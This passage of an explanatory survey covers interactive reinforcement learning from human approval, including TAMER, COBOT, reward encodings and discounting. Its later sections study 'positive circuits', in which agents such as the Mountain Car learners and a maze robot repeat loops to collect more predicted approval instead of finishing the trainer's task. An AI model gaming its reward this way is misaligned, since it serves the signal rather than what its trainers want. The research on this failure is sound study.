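# Treating human feedback as categories rather than numerical reward in interactive reinforcement learning

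## How people train agents with approval, and how it becomes a number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving numbers that rate the results. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person, the trainer, watches the agent act and provides some or all of the rating. The trainer signals approval or disapproval, or does nothing. Most systems convert these responses into numerical rewards, typically +1 for approval, −1 for disapproval and 0 for no response, and train the agent to collect as much reward as it can. Since the early 2010s, a smaller body of research has instead treated the responses as a few categories of message and tried to infer from them what the trainer wants.

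Training by approval is attractive because judging a behavior is often easier than programming or demonstrating it. A helicopter is hard to fly even in simulation, and a robot may have too many motors for simple controls. Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that someone who could operate neither can still tell good performance from bad. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare the trainer to a sports coach, who helps athletes improve at feats the coach could not perform.

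### The dog-and-rat task

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people train a virtual dog to chase rats away from a field. The dog starts each round in the centre of the screen. Every two seconds a rat appears at one of twelve points, three along each edge, and the dog runs to an edge. If it picks the edge the rat is coming from, it chases the rat away. Otherwise the rat gets into the field and disappears. The trainer can press reward, punish, or neither. Each new dog learns from scratch, and the session ends when the trainer declares the training finished.

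The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to act, which here is the point where the rat has appeared. An *action* is something the agent can do, which for the dog means running up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. With four actions and twelve states, the dog has 4¹², or nearly 17 million, possible policies. The trainer has one in mind, the *target policy*, under which the dog always runs towards the rat.

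A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action. The *return* is the sum of present and future reward, with later reward discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. If the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and no more follow, the return is 0.81 with γ = 0.9, 0.25 with γ = 0.5, and 0 with γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts. A standard reinforcement learning agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

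The dog's choices don't affect where the next rat appears, so the task is what specialists call a contextual bandit. This makes the game useful for studying what a press or a silence means, but poorly suited to studying discounting, because no direction the dog takes can lead to better or worse opportunities later.

### Designed reward and human approval

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward into the program. For the dog, the rule might be +1 whenever a rat leaves the field. This rule fixes which policies are best, and the program can apply it at every step for as long as training lasts. *Evaluative feedback* instead comes from a trainer who watches the agent and judges what it did, without showing it what to do. Because this requires no code to detect success, researchers still use it for tasks such as dexterous robotic manipulation. Many of the methods covered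 in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) work in environments with no predefined reward function and use a human teacher's assessments instead.

Human approval, however, differs from a designed reward. It arrives late, because people need time to react, and many actions get no response at all. It can also be inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) plots real-time feedback from 50 evaluators in three games, and its examples include nearly identical moments of play that received very different values. Trainers also understand the task, so their feedback may already take into account where an action is likely to lead, whereas a designed reward usually reflects only what has just happened. According to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of research on human trainers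 is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary task reward.

An *encoding* is the rule by which a trainer's response enters the learning algorithm. A *numeric encoding* gives each response a fixed number, which the agent treats as reward to maximise. The scale varies between systems. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 system by Pilarski and co-workers that used +0.5, −0.5 and, when the trainer gave no response, 0. It learned useful policies when the trainer was consistent and worse ones otherwise. With a *categorical encoding*, the agent treats each response as one of a few kinds of message and infers from it what the trainer wants.

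Converting approval into a number carries a risk that doesn't depend on how well the algorithm works. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, distinguish the agent's learning objective, such as maximising the return, from the trainer's task objective. An agent can do very well on the first and badly on the second. This can happen through positive circuits, which are loops of actions that return to their starting state with a net gain in reward, so the agent gets more reward by repeating the loop than by finishing the task.

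### COBOT: approval from a crowd

COBOT, an early system, ran into several of these difficulties. It was a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world whose users chat and act by typing commands. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) describe it in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*. In May 2000 they gave it nine actions it could take on its own initiative, including proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other, and keeping quiet. Any user could reward or punish it by typing a command, which the learning algorithm received as a positive or negative number. The researchers also treated commands that users already directed at one another, such as *hug* and *spank*, as feedback, but gave them smaller values. All feedback applied to COBOT's most recent action.

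Over five months, COBOT took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Most users, 218 of them, gave feedback 20 times or fewer. But one, "User M", gave it 594 times and clearly liked "roll calls", a local word game in which users line up behind a statement. Under the policy it learned for User M, COBOT chose roll calls with probability 0.99.

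The average reward nevertheless fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users' tastes drifted as the novelty wore off, and that satisfied users stopped responding. User M, COBOT's keenest trainer, gave less feedback even as COBOT's behaviour came to match what User M wanted. The researchers concluded that average reward, which COBOT was maximising, was an inadequate and perhaps inappropriate measure of success in such a setting.

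### TAMER, step by step

The standard example of learning from a trainer's key presses is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Knox and Stone (2008) introduced it with the game of Tetris, and their 2009 paper gives the full algorithm. The trainer presses one key for positive feedback and another for negative feedback.

It begins by working out which action a press was about. In a slow task this is easy. The dog moves once every two seconds, and the Tetris agent placed fewer than one piece per second. It is harder in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb out. There the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so a press could refer to any of several recent actions. TAMER assumes that each press has a single target and splits the credit according to the probability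 that each recent action was that target. If p is the probability density of the trainer's delay, and an action's time step began t₁ seconds and ended t₂ seconds before the press, the action's credit is

c = ∫ p(x) dx, taken from t₂ to t₁

and the credits of all the candidate actions add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone let the delay fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds with equal probability, on the grounds that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds. Take a press that lands exactly at the end of a time step. The latest action covers the last 0.15 seconds and gets no credit. The action before it covers the period from 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago, which overlaps the possible delays for 0.10 of their 0.40 seconds, so it gets 0.25. The two actions before that get 0.375 each.

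Knox and Stone accept that the single-target assumption will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm because the credit is spread out anyway. A different problem is that TAMER credits feedback only to past actions. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, which Loftin and colleagues cite, people also gave reward in anticipation of a good action, as encouragement. TAMER would credit that reward to whatever the agent had done just before.

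Next, the agent fits a model of the trainer. The model, written Ĥ(s, a), predicts the trainer's response to action a in state s. In the 2009 version the prediction is a weighted sum of features that describe the state and the action. After a press with value h, the algorithm shifts the weights w to shrink the error:

error = h − w·x

w ← w + α × error × x

Here x is the sum of the features of the recent actions, each multiplied by its credit, and α is a small step size. For the dog, the simplest choice is one feature for every pair of state and action, which turns the model into a table with 48 entries, all starting at 0. If α is 0.2 and the trainer presses punish after the dog runs left from a rat at the top, the entry for that state and action drops from 0 to −0.2. If the dog later runs up and the trainer presses reward, the entry for running up rises to 0.2. A second reward takes it to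 0.36, and a third to about 0.49. Repeated rewards move an entry towards +1 but never past it, because it is a prediction of the next response rather than a running total of past ones.

Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not explore deliberately, but if the trainer keeps punishing a bad action, that action's prediction falls below another's and the agent tries the other one. Only the order of the predictions within a state affects this choice, so the model can produce the right behaviour even if its predictions are somewhat inaccurate.

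TAMER departs from the plain +1, −1, 0 scheme in how it handles silence, when the trainer gives no explicit response to an action they could have judged. It skips the update when h = 0, treating zero as missing data rather than a middling score. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have left, satisfied with the result. Later implementations, including the one in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), have kept the rule.

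TAMER also does not add up approval over time, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0 in the return formula. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the key, so the press is a direct judgement of the behaviour and the agent does not need to work out those effects itself.

Agents trained with TAMER learned quickly. Nine people each trained a Tetris agent after two practice runs, and the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by their third game. One of the better autonomous learners of a comparable type cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. TAMER's peak performance was far below that of algorithms that search directly for a good policy, which reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. During the first five episodes of Mountain Car, agents trained by nineteen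 people outperformed a conventional reinforcement learner tuned for long-run performance, after which the two were about level. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the approach to learning from the raw images of the video game *Bowling*, where its agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes of training.

These experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn quickly from a person's approval when it is turned into a number, but weaker evidence that a number works better than some other encoding, because they mostly compared these agents with ones that had no trainer.

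### Three objections to the conversion

In *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), Loftin, Peng and colleagues acknowledged that reward-maximising algorithms had achieved some success with human trainers, but gave three reasons to distrust converting human feedback into numerical reward.

One problem is that a reward of zero is ambiguous. Suppose the dog runs up and the trainer does nothing, which counts as 0. Since 0 is better than −1, the dog might as well keep running up, but since 0 is worse than +1, perhaps it should try another direction. TAMER avoids this problem by ignoring silence, but it also loses any information the silence could have provided.

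Another problem is how large to make each reward when the trainer has more than one way to approve. If "ok" is worth +1, is "good" worth +3 or +17? Loftin and colleagues argue that, without a designed reward function to consult, any choice is likely to be arbitrary and may interfere with learning. COBOT's designers had faced the same question when they decided how much less a hug should count than an explicit reward.

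The remaining objection is that trainers change their habits while they teach. Earlier research had found that people give more neutral feedback as a session goes on, much as COBOT's users did. A fixed conversion gives silence the same value in the tenth minute as in the first, although the trainer may mean something different by it. In 2009, Knox and Stone suspected that trainers also raise their standards as the agent improves, but they had not tested the idea.

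Loftin and colleagues concluded that agents should treat feedback as categorical input and should allow explicitly for differences in how people teach.

### What a press of the approval key could mean

Rejecting one way of converting feedback into a number doesn't settle what should replace it. Zhang and colleagues list interpreting the signal correctly as one of the field's main challenges, and note that each interpretation leads to a different learning method. Suppose a rat appears at the top, the dog runs up, and the trainer presses reward.

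When the trainer's press is treated as *reward*, it counts towards the return, as it did in COBOT. TAMER is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues say it treats the press as a value, a forecast of how well things will go from here, because the trainer looks ahead. Bahrpeyma says it treats the press as a replacement for the task reward, because the agent maximises the trainer's predicted response.

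The press can also be a *label on the action*, meaning that running up is right in this state. Advise, a method that Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, compares the number of "right" and "wrong" labels for each action and allows for a trainer who sometimes makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that treat feedback as reward. Bahrpeyma's description, feedback as policy labels, fits better because the labels are direct evidence about which action is correct and are never added into a return.

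A closely related reading treats the press as *evidence about a target policy*. The press raises the probability that the trainer's intended policy has the dog run up in this state, by an amount that depends on how reliable the trainer is. Loftin and colleagues developed this approach in their 2015 paper. It also lets silence count as evidence, provided the agent can work out when this trainer tends to stay silent.

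The press could also measure an *advantage*, which is how much better running up was than what the dog's current policy would do on average in that state. COACH, a 2017 algorithm, treats feedback this way, which implies that approval for the same action should fade as the dog improves.

When the trainer can choose between "good" and "great", the press is also a *grade*. A numeric encoding would treat "great" as meaning the action was more valuable. Loftin and colleagues suggest that it could equally mean the trainer was more certain the action was correct. They also warn that it may mean neither, because the strength of a response can vary with the trainer's frustration or with how the whole session is going.

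## Choosing numbers for approval and disapproval

Most designers who encode feedback numerically use +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. In the simplest tasks, any pair that gives approval the larger number leads to the same policy. The choice of numbers matters when the trainer has a third response, when episodes differ in length, when the agent has just begun to learn, or when the program adds the trainer's numbers to the task's existing reward.

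### Two responses, one step

Suppose the trainer responds to everything the dog does, with approval worth r₊ and disapproval worth r₋. The dog's choices don't affect the next rat, so the agent only has to compare the average reward of each direction. If the trainer approves of an action in a share p of cases, its average reward is

p × r₊ + (1 − p) × r₋ = r₋ + p(r₊ − r₋)

When r₊ is greater than r₋, the average reward rises with p, so the direction with the largest share of approvals always has the highest average. For example, when the rat is at the top, a trainer who makes a few slips might approve of running up 90% of the time and of running left 20% of the time. Running up then has the higher average whichever numbers stand for approval and disapproval: 0.8 against −0.6 under +1/−1, 0.9 against 0.2 under 1/0, and 99.9 against 99.2 under 100/99.

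### Scale and offset over many steps

When an action affects what happens later, the agent has to compare returns instead. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant k gives

kr₀ + γkr₁ + γ²kr₂ + … = k(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Every policy's return changes by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best.

Adding a constant c to every reward is also harmless if the task never ends and γ is below 1:

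(r₀ + c) + γ(r₁ + c) + γ²(r₂ + c) + … = original return + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = original return + c/(1 − γ)

In an endless discounted task, adding a constant c to every reward shifts every return by the same amount, which is 10c when γ is 0.9 and 100c when it is 0.99. Any pair of values r₊ and r₋ can be made from +1 and −1 by multiplying by (r₊ − r₋)/2 and then adding (r₊ + r₋)/2. All pairs with r₊ above r₋ therefore have the same best policies, provided the trainer responds at every step. If silence stays at 0 while the other two values change, the relative spacing of the three values can change, and the best policies may change too.

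The second result does not hold when episodes can end. Over T steps, adding a constant c to every reward changes the return by c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹), or cT when γ is 1, so a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short route of two actions, both of which the trainer approves, or by a long route of five actions, three approved and two disapproved. With γ = 1 and rewards of +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, the short route returns 2 and the long one 1. Adding 1 to both rewards makes them 2 and 0, which raises the returns to 4 for the short route and 6 for the long one. The agent then learns to take the long route, although the trainer's responses have not changed.

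Designers of ordinary rewards use the sign of the per-step reward to encourage an agent to finish quickly or keep going. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) used a reward of −1 for every step before the goal in Mountain Car, so that the best policy is the fastest. In cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, they used a reward of +1 for every step that the pole stayed up. Adding 2 to each step's reward in Mountain Car would turn −1 into +1, and the car would then do best by never reaching the goal. Generous human approval can cause the same problem by creating positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn net positive reward.

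### "Bad", "ok" and "good"

With a third response, the numbers matter even in a one-step task with no silence. Take the example from Loftin and colleagues, with "ok" at +1 and the value of "good" still to be chosen. Let "bad" be worth −1, and suppose the trainer calls action A "good" half the time and "bad" half the time, but always calls action B "ok". B's average is 1. A's average depends on the value of "good":

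| Value of "good" | Average for A | Average for B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| +3 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| +17 | 8 | 1 | A |

Rescaling and shifting a three-point scale can set its two end points to any values, but can't move the middle point relative to them. The designer's real choice is therefore the fraction (ok − bad)/(good − bad). Suppose the trainer always calls B "ok" and calls A either "good" or "bad". A has the higher average reward if the trainer calls it "good" more than this fraction of the time. With "ok" worth +1 and "bad" worth −1, the fraction is 2/3 when "good" is worth +2, 1/2 when it is worth +3, and 1/9 when it is worth +17.

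A low fraction makes the agent vulnerable to trainers' mistakes. Loftin and colleagues estimated an average error rate of 8.5% for the trainers in their first two dog studies, not far below 1/9 (about 11%). If "good" is worth +17, a wrong action that receives one mistaken "good" and seven "bad" responses averages 1.25, higher than an action the trainer consistently calls "ok".

If the trainer always gave the same response to the same action, only the order of the three numbers would matter in a one-step task. But over several steps, the agent has to weigh responses against one another even when the trainer is consistent. If γ is 1, a route that earns "good" and then "bad" beats one that earns "ok" twice when "good" is worth more than +3, the same threshold as before.

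A designer who chooses +3 therefore assumes that the trainer would be equally content with steady "ok" behaviour and with an even mixture of "good" and "bad". The designer could ask the trainer whether this is true, but can't infer the answer from the word "good". This supports Loftin and colleagues' complaint that the numbers are arbitrary, but only for scales with three or more points, not for a choice between approval and disapproval. Methods that use only the order of the grades don't require the designer to choose the spacing between them.

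### Starting estimates

These results concern which policy is best once the agent's estimates are accurate. Early in training they aren't, and the effect of a response depends on how its number compares with the agent's initial estimates. Suppose every entry in the dog's table is 0, the step size is 0.2, and the dog always picks the action with the highest entry. A rat appears at the top, the dog runs left, and the trainer disapproves.

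| Approval / disapproval | New entry for running left | Entries for the other directions | Next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | −0.2 | 0 | tries another direction |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | tie, so the tie-breaking rule decides |
| 2 / 1 | 0.2 | 0 | runs left again |

Under the 2/1 encoding, each disapproval raises the entry for running left closer to 1 while the other three stay at 0, so the dog keeps running left and never learns that running up would have earned a 2. All three encodings have the same best policy, but this learner reaches it reliably only under the first. Starting every entry at 1.5 would fix the 2/1 encoding, because disapproval would then lower an entry. Occasional random actions would also help, but they would make the dog look erratic to the trainer.

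The starting value also determines when a greedy agent stops looking for something better. If "ok" is worth +1, "good" is worth +3 and every entry starts at 0, the dog will settle on the first direction that earns an "ok". If the entries start at 2, an "ok" lowers the entry and the dog keeps trying other directions until it gets a "good".

In their 2014 experiments, Knox and Stone started all their models at 0, midway between the values of the two buttons. This starting value can greatly affect how a physical robot behaves. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled robot that chose whether to turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still based on the position of an object that the trainer moved. The trainer, who was also the first author, held a remote control with one button for +1 and another for −1. All four actions started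 at 0, so Nexi picked one at random and repeated it until it received feedback.

Knox and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few early punishments from making Nexi avoid an action altogether. Nexi predicted the trainer's response to an action by averaging past responses to that action in the most similar situations. They shrank each past response towards 0, and shrank it more when the past situation was less like the present one. The program described a situation by two measurements, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a response from a situation at a distance of 1 counted for half. Under +1/−1, this weakens both approval and disapproval, but under 2/1 it would have turned approval from a distance of 1 into a 1, the same number as disapproval from an identical situation.

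### Adding approval to a task's own reward

The scale of h, the trainer's number, matters when the task already has a reward r and the agent maximises r + wh, where w is a single weight on human feedback (not one of the feature weights in TAMER's update). Multiplying r and h by the same positive constant doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Multiplying h alone by ten has the same effect as multiplying w by ten, and w sets how much task reward the agent will give up for a unit of approval. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, suppose the trainer gives h = 1 once for a detour that takes three extra steps. Without discounting, the agent prefers the detour only if w is above 3.

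There is one kind of added signal whose weight cannot change the best policy. As Bahrpeyma explains, the best policies survive if the signal is the discounted difference of a fixed potential, meaning a score Φ for each state. Moving from state s to state s′ then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In an endless discounted task with bounded scores, these terms cancel:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

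Only the score of the starting state is left, and the agent's choices can't affect that. But trainers judge actions, so their feedback doesn't naturally come as scores for states. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to convert it by scoring each state with the highest response that a TAMER model predicted there. Of the eight methods they tested, this had the least influence on learning. They took this to mean that feedback mostly shows which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are better. They acknowledged that their trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which couldn't have used information about states.

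#### Experiments on the weight

The 2010 experiment combined a finished TAMER model with SARSA(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in Mountain Car. Knox and Stone used the models trained by two of 19 people, one a typical trainer and the other the best. The models' predictions lay between −1 and 1. For each method with an adjustable number, they tried four to six powers of ten and ran each combination at least 30 times for 500 episodes. When they added predicted approval to the reward, they cut its weight by 2% after every episode, which halved it about every 34 episodes, so the agent was learning almost entirely from the task's own reward by the end.

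At its best weight, added reward beat SARSA(λ) alone in both total reward and final performance. A method that left the reward unchanged and added predicted approval only when choosing an action earned the highest total reward with both trainers' models. Because Knox and Stone reported only the best value for each method, the experiment doesn't show how much a bad weight would reduce performance.

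Starting estimates matter here too. Returns in Mountain Car are always negative, so estimates that start at 0 are too high and can only fall. On its own, SARSA(λ) did best with that start because it kept trying actions whose estimates hadn't yet fallen. When the trainer's model guided its choices, the estimates for the recommended actions fell first, while those for actions the trainer disliked stayed too high at 0. Nearly all the combined methods did better when the estimates started at about −120, roughly the return of a good policy.

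In 2012, Knox and Stone took the four most successful methods and varied the weight over a range, on Mountain Car and on cart pole. They counted a method as fully successful if it beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the trainer's model alone, in total reward and in final performance. At each method's best weight the results were:

| How the trainer's model enters | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
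| Added to the reward | beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, and the trainer's model in final performance | no significant change from SARSA(λ) alone |
| Added to the estimated return, when choosing and when updating | beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, and the trainer's model in final performance | full success |
| Added to the estimated return, only when choosing | full success | full success |
| Chooses the action outright, with a set probability | full success | full success |

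The two methods at the bottom also held up best across the range of weights, and added reward held up worst. Knox and Stone compared how each method did at its worst weight, how wide a range of weights helped, and whether any one weight worked on both tasks. They concluded that human feedback helps most when it directly guides the choice of action and doesn't change the learning update. The cart pole evidence is thin because it rests on a single model that one of the researchers had trained.

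In a follow-up in the same paper, a trainer could step in while the agent was learning. For the method that adds predicted approval only when choosing an action, Knox and Stone set the maximum weight at 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in cart pole. The trainers' models typically gave values between −2 and 2, while returns in Mountain Car run to about −100, so the weight has to make up for the difference in scale. The last method in the table doesn't need this correction because it uses only the action that the model ranks highest, so multiplying the value of every press by ten wouldn't change its behaviour.

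A later system, DQN-TAMER (2018), also avoids adding the two rewards. It trains one agent on each signal and takes a weighted average of their policies. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues described the system in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), but still considered combining the two signals effectively an open problem.

Both of Knox and Stone's experiments varied the weight given to a model already trained on the trainer's key presses, while the number assigned to each key stayed the same. They are good evidence that the weight of human feedback relative to task reward matters, but they did not test whether +3 or +17 is the better value for "good".

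### Step sizes

The size of the numbers can also change how fast an agent learns. It makes no difference to behaviour in the linear version of TAMER if the feature weights start at 0. Multiplying the value of every press by ten then makes every correction and prediction ten times larger, so the predictions stay in the same order. But neural networks usually start from small random weights, and their outputs don't change in proportion to those weights, so the same increase can produce corrections that overshoot.

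The effect is easiest to see in an agent that adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. Suppose it has two actions at 0.5 each, keeps a score for each, and uses the standard rule that changes the scores in proportion to h. With a step size of 0.1, one response of +1 raises the probability of the chosen action to 0.52, while a response of +17 raises it to 0.85. Under this rule, multiplying h by 17 has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 17, so a designer who changes one should reconsider the other. Some optimisers divide each step by the recent size of the corrections, which cancels much of the effect of multiplying every h by a constant, but not the difference between +1 and +17 within a session.

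Adding a constant to both feedback values affects this agent too. If approval is 2 and disapproval is 1, a disapproval has h = 1 and makes the disapproved action *more* likely on the next try. Averaged over many tries, the constant cancels out because the agent's other action gets the same boost whenever it comes up. But a person who trains an agent for fifteen minutes may not give it enough responses for the constant to cancel out.

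### Repeated presses

Knox and Stone defend +1 and −1 as an intuitive, though not infallible, choice similar to what other researchers had used. They add that two buttons allow richer feedback than they seem to. Trainers can press at any time, so pressing faster makes the feedback stronger, and TAMER spreads credit over recent actions, which produces many values between and beyond the two numbers. In their 2014 studies, they told trainers that the rate of feedback determined its strength, but didn't tell them what a press was worth. In the earlier Tetris study, they told people they could press a key several times "to add strength", and suggested rewarding a move heavily if the agent had been slow to produce it.

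With this scheme, the trainer sets the numerical value of "good". A trainer who presses once for "ok", twice for "good" and once on the other key for "bad" produces the values in the +2 row of the earlier table. A more enthusiastic trainer who presses four times for "good" would lead the agent to choose A. This is better than leaving the decision to a programmer who doesn't know the trainer, provided that people press more when they value an action more. The Tetris advice departs from this assumption because it ties extra presses to how long the trainer has had to wait.

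Loftin and colleagues' doubts about the strength of a response also apply to the number of presses. A trainer may press punish five times out of frustration because the dog has made the same mistake all afternoon, not because the latest action was worse. It is more plausible to treat extra presses as a sign of certainty, since a trainer is unlikely to hit the wrong key by accident several times in a row. But repetition is less helpful for ruling out errors of judgement, since a trainer who has misread the situation will be just as confident pressing the wrong key three times as pressing it once.

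Loftin and colleagues allowed only one strength of reward and one of punishment in their strategy-aware learners, and counted only the last response to each action. If a trainer presses reward twice by mistake and then presses punish, a learner that adds up presses records +1, while theirs records a punishment. The trainer can therefore correct an error immediately, without having to outweigh it later. However, a trainer who means "much better" cannot express it.

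## Deciding whether approval should be added up over time

A designer who feeds human approval into a standard reinforcement learning agent must choose the discount factor γ, which sets how much future approval counts. Designers usually set γ close to 1 for rewards they write themselves. With human approval, a γ that high can teach the agent to avoid the goal its trainer wants it to reach, because the approval stops once it gets there.

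### Positive circuits

Suppose a robot has to walk down a corridor, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal at the far end. The trainer approves of every step towards the goal (+1) and does nothing when the robot steps back (0). The robot is now one step from the goal. If it walks in, it earns 1 and the episode is over. If it steps back, then forward, then back again for ever, its return is

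0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

| γ | Return from entering the goal | Return from pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.75 |

Pacing is a positive circuit, and it becomes the better choice once γ passes about 0.62. Knox and Stone give a general version of the sum. A loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 50 when γ is 0.99. To make the goal worth more than the loop, the corridor trainer would have to press the reward key about fifty times as the robot arrived. When γ is 1, the loop's return is infinite, so no number of presses would be enough.

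If the trainer punished each step back with −1, pacing would no longer increase the robot's total reward, and the robot would walk to the goal. But a single loop that the trainer doesn't punish enough can keep the robot from the goal, and most tasks contain many loops.

Researchers had already met this problem with rewards written by programmers. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide a learner, and in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some of its well-known "bugs" to extra rewards that don't come from a potential, which is a fixed score for each state. With a potential and no discounting, the agent loses whatever extra reward it gained by moving from A to B when it moves back, so it can't gain extra reward by going in circles. The corridor trainer breaks this rule by giving 1 for a step forward and taking nothing away for a step back.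 They also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, additions based on a potential are the only ones that are safe in every task. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other addition may change the best policy for the worse.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone connected these loops with human trainers and named the positive circuits problem. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (2016) lists this problem among the biggest complications in training by human reward, along with the difficulty of working out which action a response was about.

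### The bias towards approval

Knox and Stone looked at earlier experiments and found that people praise more readily than they criticise, which makes positive circuits more common. In a study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. Over all of training, 69.8% of responses were positive.

Knox and Stone then added up the feedback from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car. Of these, 45 gave more approval than disapproval, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

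All these agents discounted future reward heavily. Thomaz and Breazeal used a γ of 0.75, and TAMER uses 0. The figures therefore show how people respond to an agent that makes ordinary mistakes, but not to one that repeats a cycle of actions to collect approval.

Earlier systems that learned from human reward discounted future reward heavily. With a programmed reward, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone found values of 0.7 (COBOT), 0.75 (two systems), 0.9 (two systems) and 0.99 in six systems that used human reward, and had to get some of these by email. Even the system with a γ of 0.99 discounted heavily, because it acted every 5 milliseconds, so reward one second ahead counted for only about 13% of its value. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before. Knox and Stone suspected that the positivity of human reward was one cause, since an agent with a higher γ would have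 tended to fail.

### What happens as γ rises

Knox and Stone tested this on Mountain Car with models of 19 trainers, built from records of the earlier TAMER study. A SARSA(λ) learner, with a short search ahead, used each model's predictions as its reward. It practised for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 values of γ, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top of the hill.

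At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top by the end of training. The same happened with 18 of the 19 models at γ = 0.99. The cars still learned to collect approval. For every trainer's model, the car collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 learners, and each repeated roughly the same circuit of positions and speeds until time ran out. Many had driven well at first and got worse once they had learned that the circuit brought more predicted approval.

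But the trainers had given this feedback to agents that maximized only the next response, and they might have responded differently to a car that circled. In a further experiment, people therefore trained agents with different values of γ from the start. The task was a maze of 30 squares in which a robot frog, "Kermitbot", had to find water. The shortest route took 19 moves, and each move lasted about 0.8 seconds. Trainers worked through a web browser, and the half whose robots did best earned 25% more.

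The agent, later named VI-TAMER, combined TAMER's model of the trainer with value iteration, a standard planning method. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the return available from each square and repeatedly applies the update

V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

where Ĥ is TAMER's prediction and s′ is the square to which the action leads. The program updated all 30 squares about 40 times between moves. Its behaviour was therefore close to the best possible for the trainer's feedback so far, and Knox and Stone could attribute differences between groups to γ rather than to poor planning.

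After Knox and Stone removed unusable records, 42 trainers remained, between 7 and 10 at each of five values of γ. Success fell steadily as γ rose. Compared with γ = 0, the drop in the number of robots that reached the water all five times was statistically significant at γ = 0.9 and very clear at γ = 1, but not significant at γ = 0.7. At every γ, each robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of approval to disapproval than any robot that did. Knox and Stone also searched the trainers' models for loops with a net gain and found at least one in 35 of the 42.

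They considered making every response negative, which would give the agent a reason to finish quickly, but rejected the idea. It works only if the designer knows in advance that every way of ending the episode is a success. If the maze also had a pit that was closer than the water, a robot that received only disapproval would do best by jumping into the pit.

### Counting only the next response

The simplest remedy is to set γ to 0, as TAMER does. The agent then has no reason to go around a loop to collect more reward, because it doesn't add up rewards over time. Learning also becomes much easier, because the agent only has to predict the trainer's next response, and designers can use any standard supervised learning method.

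With γ = 0, the trainer has the burden of judging each action by where it leads and conveying that judgement for every situation that matters. The resulting model can represent a policy but not the purpose behind it. Suppose the trainer teaches the frog to turn left at a junction because the water lies that way. The agent learns that left is good at that junction, but it learns nothing about the water. If a wall later blocks the left-hand passage, nothing it has learned would lead it to look for another route.

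### Treating the task as continuing

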